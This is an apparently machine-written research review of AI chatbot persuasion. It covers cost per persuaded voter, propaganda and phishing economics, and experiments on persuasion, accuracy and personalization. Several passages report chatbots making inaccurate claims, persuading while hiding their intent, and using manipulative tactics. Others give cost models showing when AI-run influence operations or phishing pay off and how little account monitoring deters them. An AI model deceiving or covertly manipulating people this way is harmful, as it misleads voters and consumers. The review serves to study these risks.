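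share of chatbot effect that survives ÷ share of ad effect that survives > $3.68 ÷ $0.05 ≈ 74

If 1% of the ad's effect remains, the chatbot has to retain 74% of its own. If 14% remains, the chatbot would have to be about ten times as persuasive outside the laboratory as in it.

### Which discount is right

The 1% figure may be about right for ads. Hewitt and colleagues' corrected estimate for American campaign ads, mentioned earlier, is also about 1%. Chen and colleagues point to evidence that campaign contact in general elections often has minimal effects and that experts overestimate persuasion. However, their method makes the figure slightly too low. They asked the experts how much of the effect would remain one day after a real viewing, then applied the answer to an effect that had already faded for weeks, which counts some of the fading twice.

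The $50 price is harder to defend as a general figure. *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election* (2025) found that the Labor Party paid A$5.0 million for 292 million views, or about A$17 per 1,000 views (roughly US$12 at the time). The United Australia Party paid A$42 per 1,000 in the same election. In *Follow Nudges without Budges*, health messages on X cost $34 per 1,000 views, and Chen and colleagues' own unpaid-recruitment ads on Meta cost $14 per 1,000 accounts reached. People can scroll past most of these ads, so a view of one is probably worth less than a view of an unskippable YouTube ad. Still, $50 looks like the price in a crowded American election season, and a foreign influence operation or a fraudster could advertise at another time.

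One argument for not discounting the chatbot's effect is that the experts' discount for ads is mostly for inattention, and the $3.68 already excludes everyone who ignored the chatbot. But a "conversation" here requires only one typed statement, while the median participant in the experiment typed about four. In the gift-card campaign, 59% of the people who opened the chat typed nothing, and only 73 typed two or more statements. Counting only those 73 raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to $73. Hedrih adds that participants knew they were talking to an AI as part of a scientific study, which may have made it seem more neutral than a campaign's chatbot would. If a campaign's chatbot had half the laboratory effect, the range of $48 to $74 would become $96 to $147.

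Prolific is the exception, since the original experiment also recruited there and the 5-point effect should carry over fairly well. But that panel has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people.

Newer models don't change the calculation much. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven more recent chatbots. Those in the first of its two experiments raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 points immediately after the conversation, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. If the chatbot is one and a half times as persuasive as the ad, the ratio it needs falls from 74 to 49. Ads would then be cheaper whenever more than about 2% of their effect lasted.

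The improvement may also be smaller than the ratio suggests. The older chatbot in the 2025 study also moved support by 20.3 points, compared with 19.1 for the human ad. The chatbot's effect was therefore the same in both studies, and the gap widened because the human message had less effect. The later participants may have been harder to persuade, in which case equal points would mean a better chatbot, or the later video may have been weaker. The ratio within a single experiment is the safer number to use, but it does not show that conversations are getting more persuasive every year.

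The cost per persuaded voter also depends on when the effect is measured. Immediately after the conversation, the chatbot's effect was about 13 points, which gives $28 per persuaded voter rather than $74. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) contacted participants again five to ten months after conversations on British policy issues. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original. If the effect of Chen and colleagues' chatbot faded in the same way, each person still persuaded after most of a year would have cost about $200. The corresponding figure for ads is unknown, so these results don't show which method is cheaper in the long run. If the effect fades this much, a campaign would have to talk to people shortly before the decision it cares about or pay for their attention again.

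### How many people the money can reach

A low price per voter is of little use if few people will talk to the chatbot. In Chen and colleagues' unpaid campaign, 650 of the 14,523 accounts clicked the ad, and only 55 of those typed something to the chatbot. Paying people $1 raised participation, but even then fewer than 1% of those who saw the ad typed at least two statements.

That rate gave the earlier estimate of 57,000 people persuaded out of 130 million. Showing them all one YouTube ad would persuade about 65,000 if 1% of the laboratory effect survived, and about 910,000 if 14% did. Ads are also quicker to scale. YouTube's planning figures suggested that a month's campaign could reach 42 million viewers. Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods. That conclusion still holds under the changes to their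 assumptions, and most of the changes strengthen it.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. The company behind such a chatbot would not need to buy ads to start the conversation, so it would avoid the $3.63 for attention and pay only the $0.05 for the AI. With a 5-point effect, that is $1 per persuaded voter. In the table of ad costs, an ad gets near that price only if well over 1% of its laboratory effect survives. At the experts' median of 14%, it costs $1.16 at the top of Google's price range and $0.39 at the bottom. This calculation shows what such a company could do and is not evidence that any company does it.

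### Automated propaganda and phishing

Well before these trials, Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much language models could save a propagandist on writing. He used press reports on Russian operations, which paid workers $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and expected 5 to 25 posts an hour from each. A human-written post therefore cost about $0.44 on average. The AI cost for a short post was $0.0006 to $0.024.

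Musser doubted that most operations would let the model post unsupervised, so he assumed that a worker would check every draft. AI then saves money if

(human cost per post ÷ α + AI cost per draft) ÷ p < human cost per post

where α is how many times faster checking is than writing, and p is the share of drafts good enough to use. Suppose a worker can check five drafts in the time it takes to write one and that three-quarters of them are usable. The cost per post is then ($0.088 + $0.01) ÷ 0.75, or about $0.13, a saving of 70%. Over 10 million posts, a number that several governments had already exceeded on Twitter, the bill falls from $4.4 million to $1.3 million. On average across Musser's simulations, AI broke even when only about a quarter of its drafts were usable.

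Musser's cost model is out of date in one respect, because current systems write usable short posts nearly every time and can work without a person approving each one. Without that checking, 10 million posts would cost about $100,000 at Musser's prices. But mediocre models could already cut the cost from $4.4 million to $1.3 million in 2023. Better models can save at most the remaining $1.3 million, and only for an operation large enough to write 10 million posts.

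Musser also asked whether an AI company could cancel these savings by monitoring for misuse. He assumed that the company would close an account each time it caught a propagandist, and that opening another would take a worker half an hour to two hours, which costs about $7 at these wages. If the propagandist had no other model to use, catching 1% to 10% of outputs would eliminate the benefit of AI. If a downloadable model was even 90% as good, the propagandist would switch to it, and monitoring could add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts. Downloadable models have improved greatly since then, so closing accounts at an AI company probably costs a large operation very little.

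The costs above exclude distribution. Musser warns that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. Ads can replace the fake accounts, but writing then looks like an even smaller share of the cost. At $14 per 1,000 people, showing one post to 10,000 people costs $140, and a $0.44 writer's fee would add about 0.3%.

Phishing, in which a criminal poses as a trusted sender to get passwords or money, has a different cost structure because sending an email costs almost nothing. Musser observed in 2023 that research on AI phishing had modeled its impact without asking whether the AI paid for itself. The prices above allow a rough estimate. A criminal who buys a record for $0.20 and holds a $0.05 AI conversation with each person on the list spends $0.25 per target. If one target in a thousand pays, the scheme breaks even at $250 per victim. The $0.05 is an upper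 limit on the AI cost, since most people would never reply. The estimate leaves out the costs of getting past spam filters and collecting the money, which may be larger. At these prices, the cost of data and AI would not deter a criminal who expects to take more than a few hundred dollars from each victim.

### The costs that fall and the costs that remain

How much AI saves depends on whether the work grows with the audience. A person writes a broadcast ad once, however many people see it, but a conversation takes someone's time for every person reached. Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' first study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and in later studies the team paid professional canvassers £140 an hour. The table combines these figures with Chen and colleagues' figure of $3.63 for attention and wage figures from Musser, assuming that a worker handles one conversation at a time and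 that a pound is worth $1.30.

| Who does the talking | Cost of the talking | Cost of attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $0.05 | $3.63 | $3.68 |
| Propaganda worker, $1.41–9.53 an hour | $0.33–2.22 | $3.63 | $3.96–5.85 |
| Professional canvasser, £140 an hour | about $42 | $3.63 | about $46 |

AI cuts the total cost of persuading one person by more than 90% for someone who would otherwise hire professional canvassers, but by only 7% to 37% for an operation that pays very low wages. Chen and colleagues' conversations were fairly short, so $0.05 may underestimate the cost of a 14-minute conversation, but even at $0.25 the AI would cost less than the worst-paid propagandist. A harmful group that already had cheap labor therefore gains more in convenience than in money, unless the AI is also more persuasive than the workers it replaces. The greatest savings go to those who could never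 have afforded skilled persuaders.

The ad system removes different obstacles. Its customers don't have to compile a list, work out who is likely to respond or negotiate with publishers, and they can start with a couple of hundred dollars. They still have to pay for attention, and the price of an ad and the share of people who respond to it set a minimum cost per conversation. That minimum was high in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, where the two X campaigns for which the researchers could count new followers cost $164 per new follower. A click in the four campaigns cost between $2.17 and $4.19.

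If the AI became free, Chen and colleagues' cost per persuaded voter on Meta would fall only from $74 to $73, while doubling the response to the ad would nearly halve it. Anyone trying to make harmful persuasion expensive can therefore do more through the price and availability of attention than through the price of AI-generated text, at least where the persuader has to buy attention. That approach would not affect a buyer who contacts people from a broker's list, or a company whose users come to it.

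## Controlled experiments: how far AI persuades and what audience data adds

The estimated cost of persuading a voter depends on one laboratory result, the 5 percentage point increase in support for an immigration policy that remained about a month after people talked to Chen and colleagues' chatbot. Other experiments show how typical that increase is. In most of them, researchers pay people to take part online, ask for their opinion, randomly assign them to a persuasive or a neutral conversation, and then ask again. Because assignment is random, any reliable difference between the groups afterwards comes from the persuasion.

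### Candidates and policies

Hause Lin and colleagues tested how well chatbots persuade voters around elections in three countries and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. In the United States, 2,306 people rated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of them. Participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to a Nature Asia press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In a commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the gain for the chatbot's candidate at about 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale after three rounds of messages.

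People who initially opposed the chatbot's position moved further. The shift was almost 4 points for Trump supporters who heard the case for Harris, and up to 10 points in Canada and Poland, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Scientific American reported that about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles took part. The effect also reached double digits in a test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) leads with a shift of 10 points or more among opposition voters "in many cases", which describes the other tests better than the American presidential race. Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, while many Massachusetts voters had probably never thought much about psychedelics, which may explain most of the gap.

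*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* at the same time, covered far more issues. In it, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The average chatbot moved agreement by 9.4 percentage points. The researchers varied the model's size, training, instructions and information about the person. A model built with ten times the computing power gained only about 1.6 points. Instructions mattered more. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect by 27% over simply telling it to be persuasive. Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned language in general, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

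The instruction about facts does not make every model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues gave it to newer models in 2025. It raised the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 pp but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0 pp. Anyone who wants the most persuasive chatbot therefore has to test each model, because a published instruction may make a new one less persuasive.

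These studies measure persuasion differently. Lin and Hackenburg report how far the average rating moved, whereas Chen reports how many more people ended up supporting the policy. If a hundred people each move 5 points up a 0–100 scale, the number who cross from opposition to support could be two or twenty, depending on how many started just below the middle. An effect of 20 percentage points in one study and 3 points in another can therefore come from conversations that differ much less in persuasiveness than those figures do.

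### Against ads and experts

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with 19,145 people to compare AI with real campaign ads. On immigration, the chatbots beat the ad, as already described. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the ad with a blank page, so the researchers took the ad's effect from their earlier study and adjusted it to fit the new participants. This gave an estimate of 5.9 percentage points for the ad, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The second experiment tested four models but included no ad, so the direct comparison covers only immigration. The researchers measured every effect right after the message.

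The video also took less of people's time than the chatbot. It lasted 30 to 60 seconds. In the first experiment, a typical chatbot wrote 614 words, which take about two and a half minutes to read, and the participant also had to type replies. The ad may have persuaded people more per minute of attention, which matters to anyone who has to buy that attention.

In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI in text conversations. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 87 of the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes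 of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed agreement compared with a neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers chosen at random | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The researchers then invited the debaters back for eight hours of coaching, and 43 came. They could practice against the AI, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which may have been chance. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment separately, fell from 6.0 to 4.1 pp.

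The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each one, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. With the limits in place, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 pp, with a margin of error of about ±1.7 pp.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, or roughly 2.6 points for each halving of the claims. By the same arithmetic, doubling the 37 claims would add another 2.6 points, but people would need time to read them. Six replies of 294 words already take seven to eight minutes to read in a 14-minute conversation, so twice as much text would fill all of it. The calculation assumes that the claims cause the persuasion, which the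 slowdown can't prove because it changed length, speed and claims together. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, however, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in effect.

### Training for persuasion and its cost in accuracy

The post-training in the *Science* study resembles the ad testing described earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict, from an unfinished exchange, how persuaded the person would be at the end. At each turn, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. Advertisers have to show people weaker variants to find the best one, but here the person sees only the reply the model selects. The method increased the persuasive effect of models that anyone can download by an average of 2.3 percentage points.

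It also made a small version of Llama, Meta's downloadable model, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A fraudster or propagandist can run such a model beyond any AI company's control. But the experiment still depended on OpenAI for its scoring model, which was a version of GPT-4o adapted through a service the company sells. Downloadable models have since improved enough that one could probably do the scoring.

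The data is harder to copy, because the scoring model needs conversations whose effect is known. At the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid on Prolific, 56,283 of them would cost about $135,000, which is too much for most small fraud rings but very little for a government. Hackenburg and colleagues published two dozen example conversations from the debater study but had to withhold the rest under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. This was partly because transcripts labeled with their persuasive effect could train persuasion models. A company with a popular chatbot doesn't need to buy such data, since its users supply the conversations and it can see what they do next.

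The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. A model with web access checked 466,769 claims from the *Science* conversations and rated 81% of them accurate; its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to rely on facts and evidence and 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 percentage points. Conversations with that combination contained about 22 checkable claims each, four times the average, and 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

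Making false claims does not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but persuaded people no better. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK institute AISI's own summary, suggests that a model that has to make many claims runs out of reliable ones and uses weaker ones. Ordering a chatbot to lie would then not help a propagandist, who would also have no reason to stop it from lying. Audiences cannot be relied on to notice false claims. In the debater study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to people's sense that the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

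Where the claims are true, much of this is rational persuasion in El-Sayed and colleagues' sense, because the chatbot gives reasons that a person could check. But few people can check 22 claims in 15 minutes, and if three in ten are wrong, the method misleads them whether or not anyone intended it. In all three countries Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had instructed all of them to stick to facts.

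### What lasts

About a third of the effect in Lin's American experiment remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai. Chen and colleagues' earlier chatbot kept 38% of its effect over a similar period. In the debater study, the AI kept 14% of its effect after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 percentage points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

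If the effect kept fading at the first month's rate, almost none of it would remain after ten months. The 14% therefore suggests that most of the loss comes early and that a small part of the change is fairly durable, although these are different studies on different topics. Some changes in belief last longer. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which conversations with a language model weakened belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% for at least two months. Those conversations gave people evidence against a specific factual claim, and such evidence may stay with them longer than an argument about tax policy.

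### From opinions to actions

Most of these experiments measure what people say they think, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured what they did. The researchers had 14,779 people in the UK talk with a chatbot for about seven minutes, either about one of eight real petitions or about something neutral. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

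How much a version of the chatbot changed opinions barely predicted how many signatures it got. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second, and neither differs reliably from zero. This correlation is r in the formula for testing on the wrong outcome, where it multiplies the whole gain, so a campaign that tuned its chatbot on opinion surveys would gain almost no extra signatures.

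The true correlation could be higher, because noisy measurements pull correlations toward zero. The eight strategies were also close together on signatures, from 16.2 to 23.7 pp, which makes a pattern harder to detect. But the instruction to rely on information about the issue, which was among the best at changing opinions, produced the fewest signatures. Opinions also moved mostly among people who did not support the cause at the start, while signatures came mostly from people who already did.

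The result was similar for donations. In the last of the debater study's experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking with the AI or with a professional fundraiser. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by 7. Fundraisers normally work by voice and in person, so typing put them at a disadvantage. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither group gave detectably more than people whose original chat had been neutral.

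Shopping choices were much easier to influence than political ones. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the catalog as "sponsored" and promoted those titles in different ways.

| How the sponsored books appeared | Share who chose one |
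|---|---|
| At the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First among a chatbot's neutral suggestions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The label made no statistically reliable difference, which weakens the case for rules that rely on disclosure. Hiding the chatbot's intent to persuade reduced the effect, but only 14.6% of people in that group reported any bias. Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone $1 in place of the book. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as the rest, and when they learned about the promotion, only about 5 percentage points more of them switched to the cash.

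The experiment probably overstates how easily a seller can steer people, because one novel can often stand in for another and a reader gives up little by taking the suggestion. It probably also understates the harm. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse than the others, but a real seller would promote whatever earned the most, which might be a poor product.

None of these designs separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, tested Google's own Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, the UK and India on questions of policy, finance and health. In one condition, they told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but no tactics and told it not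 to deceive. A control group read cards that were just as one-sided.

The model could change beliefs and behavior, and results differed by subject and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it persuaded. A company that scans its chatbot's output for such tactics would therefore catch a real fault in how the chatbot tries to persuade people, but still not know how much it influences them.

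### What a personal profile adds

The gain from targeting is how much more a tailored message persuades people than the best single message does. Few studies have measured it, and most of the optimistic results come from the first years of generative AI.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz et al., 2024) found that messages written by ChatGPT worked better when they matched the reader's personality or politics. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political ads were more persuasive when tailored to personality. Both studies used models built on GPT-3, which is several generations old. Francesco Salvi and colleagues set GPT-4 against human debaters. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) summarizes their result as an advantage of about 80% for GPT-4 when it had its opponent's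 demographic details. Without those details, GPT-4 still did better than the humans, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Other studies found little benefit from personalization. Hackenburg and Margetts reported in 2024 that GPT-4's political messages persuaded equally well with and without personal data. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that most kinds of AI message shifted opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, though one interactive approach had no reliable effect on opinions about immigration. It found no evidence that tailored messages did better than a single generic one. According to AISI, personalization added less than 1 percentage point in the *Science* study.

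Ben Tappin and colleagues tested a set of existing political messages and used the results to choose the best one for each group. Timm and colleagues report that this targeting was 70% more effective than sending everyone the single best message. But targeting by several attributes worked no better than targeting by one.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written ads against human-written ones. When both were tailored to the viewer's personality, 400 participants chose the AI ads 51.1% of the time, which is a tie. When both used general appeals such as authority or popularity, 800 participants chose the AI ads 59.1% of the time. The study did not compare personalized ads with general ones, so it does not show which kind works better. The results suggest that a seller without a copywriter loses nothing by using AI.

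Caffier and colleagues compared tailored with generic appeals. Participants saw six short posts from cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. Some posts suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some suited someone with the opposite traits. In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts did not reliably raise more than generic ones. In the second, with 642, a tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus and a generic one 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Because all six charities shared the same ten cents, a tailored post may have taken money from the others without increasing the total.

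Readers in the second experiment rated the AI's generic posts 4.94 out of 7, its tailored posts 4.93 and its mismatched posts 4.55. On that measure, tailoring did not raise ratings, and using wrong data lowered them. However, the mismatched posts were wrong about nearly everything, while a broker's file is more likely to be wrong about one trait in four, and the experiment did not test that level of error.

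In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 participants argue with a chatbot that took the opposite side. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size, and in some conversations the chatbot received these readings and instructions to adapt its tone to them. Before participants knew about this, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive than the non-adaptive one on a seven-point scale. Across all four conversations, including those after the researchers told them, their opinions moved 0.57 points further toward the chatbot's side when it adapted.

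The result is striking, but the sample was very small and the design doesn't isolate the effect of the heartbeat data. The comparison chatbot lacked both the readings and the instructions. The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more statements, and that change of style might have persuaded people regardless of whose readings it used. Repeating the test with another person's readings would show whether the data mattered.

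### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once the studies stand side by side with what each one used as its baseline.

| Study | Tailored message compared with | Data used | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Message for the opposite type of person | Politics, personality | About $2 in $100 donated |
| GPT-4 debates | Human debater | Demographics | About 80% |
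| Tappin and colleagues | Best single message | A few demographics | 70% |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Generic message by the same model | Demographics | None |
| Argyle and colleagues | One generic AI message | Personal profile | None found |
| The *Science* study | Same models without the data | Simple and detailed profiles | Under 1 pp |
| Caffier and colleagues | Generic appeal | Four demographic traits | None, then 2.6% of the bonus |
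| Wei and colleagues | Chatbot without readings or instructions | Heart rate, pupils | 0.57 points in opinion (of 7) |

The $2 in the first row is how much more donors gave to a politician who used liberal messages instead of conservative ones, for each standard deviation by which the donor was more liberal. Because liberals prefer liberal messages, the comparison measures the harm of sending the wrong message as much as the benefit of sending the right one. A good neutral message might have done nearly as well as the matched one. The comparison with human debaters doesn't separate the value of the data from GPT-4's skill at debating. The gain from audience data is usually small when the baseline is a strong generic message from the same model.

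Tappin's 70% is hard to reconcile with the other results because its baseline was demanding. The method may explain the difference. Tappin's team knew from testing which message worked on which group, whereas a model given a profile has to guess, and may produce a stereotype of what a group such as older conservatives likes. If so, records of how similar people responded are much more valuable than a list of traits, and ad platforms have many such records.

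In a conversation, the generic baseline is also partly personalized, because the chatbot can use what the person writes. Someone who says she is worried about her mother's hospital reveals more than her age and postcode would. The sender then gets most of the useful personal information without separate audience data. This can't be the whole explanation, since Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain even for messages that people simply read.

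How much tailoring helps probably also depends on the subject. If facts about a policy persuade most people in the same direction, as the claim counts in the *Science* and debater studies suggest, the best message is nearly the same for everyone and tailoring adds little. A phone or a charity can appeal to people for different reasons, so a profile is more useful. That fits the small gains in Caffier's second experiment and in the iPhone ads that Matz and colleagues tailored to extraverts, but nobody has tested political and commercial messages with the same data and the same baseline.

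The studies also measure different outcomes. Wei's participants rated the sensing chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive, but their opinions moved by less than half as much. In Caffier's experiments, how persuasive people found a post correlated with how much they gave at between 0.34 and 0.38. Tailoring may therefore make a message feel more convincing without changing opinions or behavior much, and studies that ask people to rate messages will tend to report larger benefits.

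In an experiment with only 33 people, Timm and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini moved opinions in the intended direction 51% of the time when it debated people using personal details and made-up statistics, compared with 32% for a written human argument. The two conditions differed in author, format, use of personal data and honesty of the evidence, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these factors.

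Buying personal data can be worthwhile even if it adds less than 1 percentage point to the persuasive effect. If a conversation costs $3.68 and a broker's record costs $0.20, the record raises the cost by 5.4%. Buying it is worthwhile if it increases the effect by more than 5.4%, or about half a point on the *Science* study's average of 9.4. At these prices, personal data roughly breaks even for political persuasion, and a sender who already has it would benefit from using it.

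### What paid participants cannot show

Everyone in these studies agreed to pay attention, and most received money for it. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded from the petition experiments that getting people to engage may be the main obstacle, more than choosing the right technique. A researcher's chatbot may also seem more neutral than a campaign's. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people whom the researchers led to see the model as politically biased were less likely to call it persuasive and less willing to let an AI challenge their views again. A campaign would therefore have a reason to hide that it runs a chatbot.

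Participants also heard no opposing arguments. Vargiu and Nai point out that real voters meet many competing messages, and that the effects of two chatbots on opposite sides might largely cancel out. Experimental evidence on personalization is limited. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), most experiments with language models used the same message for everyone, and most relied on one-off tasks such as rating a single text.

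Another limit is that researchers may not cause real harm, so Akbulut and colleagues could offer only small stakes. No one can randomly assign pensioners to a convincing investment fraud and count the losses, so the experiments provide the least evidence about the victims of most concern. A charity donation of a few pence is the closest substitute, but a poor one, because the donor is giving a windfall to a cause she can look up.

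The largest gap in the evidence is delivery optimization. The studies in the table test whether it helps to tailor a message to the person, but not how much a sender gains by finding the right person for a fixed message. The petition results suggest that this gain could be large, since most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, and a list of those people would have helped the campaign more than better wording.

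## Field experiments: message testing on real audiences

Field experiments test political messages on people who, unlike survey participants, are not paid to read them or watch an ad to the end. Researchers change what some people receive in the mail, at the front door or in a Facebook feed, and compare them with people who receive nothing or something else. These trials are expensive, so campaigns usually test ads on survey participants and hope the ad that does best there also does best with the public.

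### What campaigns gain from testing

Swayable, an American company, runs these surveys for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. It gave Hewitt and colleagues every test of a candidate video that it ran around the 2018 and 2020 elections: 146 experiments on 617 ads, with more than 500,000 respondents. Because the archive is complete, campaigns could not withhold the results of ads that did poorly. Four of the eight researchers have a financial interest in Swayable, which benefits from a finding that testing is worthwhile, but the other four analyzed the raw data independently.

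The average ad raised support for its candidate by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in lower-level races in 2020 and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. An ad commonly does 50% better or worse than the average. To see whether anyone could predict the better ads, research assistants coded each one for features that scholars or consultants think matter, such as tone, messenger, emotion and use of facts. A feature could have shown the same reliable effect across elections in 39 cases, but did so in only one. Pushier ads made people view the candidate more favorably in both sets of 2020 races, but they did not reliably win more votes. According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the main features together explained 0% to 39% of the differences in effect on vote choice, depending on the election. If rules of thumb predict an ad's effect this poorly, a newcomer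 who can test ads loses little by not knowing them.

Hewitt and colleagues then simulated how many votes testing would add. They assumed that television ads win one vote per $200 spent, that an ad costs $15,000 to make and that a test costs $2.50 per respondent. A campaign with $1 million would win about 5,000 votes without testing and 1,581 more with it, a gain of 32%. With $5 million, it would win 25,000 votes without testing and 15,197 more with it, a gain of 61%.

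Much of the smaller campaign's disadvantage comes from the cost of making ads, which generative AI reduces. Suppose a campaign has $500,000, tests each ad on 1,000 people, and finds that half of the variation in scores reflects real differences between ads. The testing formula and the prices above give these rough results.

| What the campaign tests | Money left for airtime | Votes won |
|---|---|---|
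| Nothing | $500,000 | 2,500 |
| Three ads made by people | $447,500 | 2,900 |
| Ten ads made by people | $325,000 | 2,500 |
| Ten ads made by AI at almost no cost | $475,000 | 3,700 |

Cheap ads would therefore help small campaigns most, if AI versions vary as much as human ones do. All these figures also assume that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion between the survey and the public. Hewitt and colleagues know of no test of that assumption, and the effect of an ad that wins a survey could also fade faster than those of its rivals.

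### How small the effects are outside a survey

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Campaigns had sent mail, calls or canvassers to some voters and not to others. In the last two months before a general election, the average effect on candidate choice was zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that contact persuades one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate the evidence allowed was one in 175.

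Inattention cannot fully explain the zero effect, because canvassers in Kalla and Broockman's own experiments spoke to voters face to face. The researchers think that by the last weeks of a campaign, voters know the candidates' parties and have already heard the arguments. Contact did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels do not decide the choice. The zero effect is therefore a good baseline for a presidential race but a poor one for a fake investment, since few people have a lifelong loyalty to a legitimate investment.

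One canvassing group ran experiments early in the campaign to learn which kinds of voters responded, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report in *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* that this produced 9.3 votes per 100 conversations in one Senate race. The method needed a large organization and worked only in some elections. Ad platforms automate a similar search, but for people who will click or buy.

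In the largest experiment on digital political ads, Meta removed all political ads from some participants' feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users who had agreed to let researchers alter their feeds. Facebook users in the comparison group saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarization or opinions of the candidates. Removing only the ads that advertisers had targeted using customer lists, records of website visits or lookalike audiences had no detectable effect on these outcomes either.

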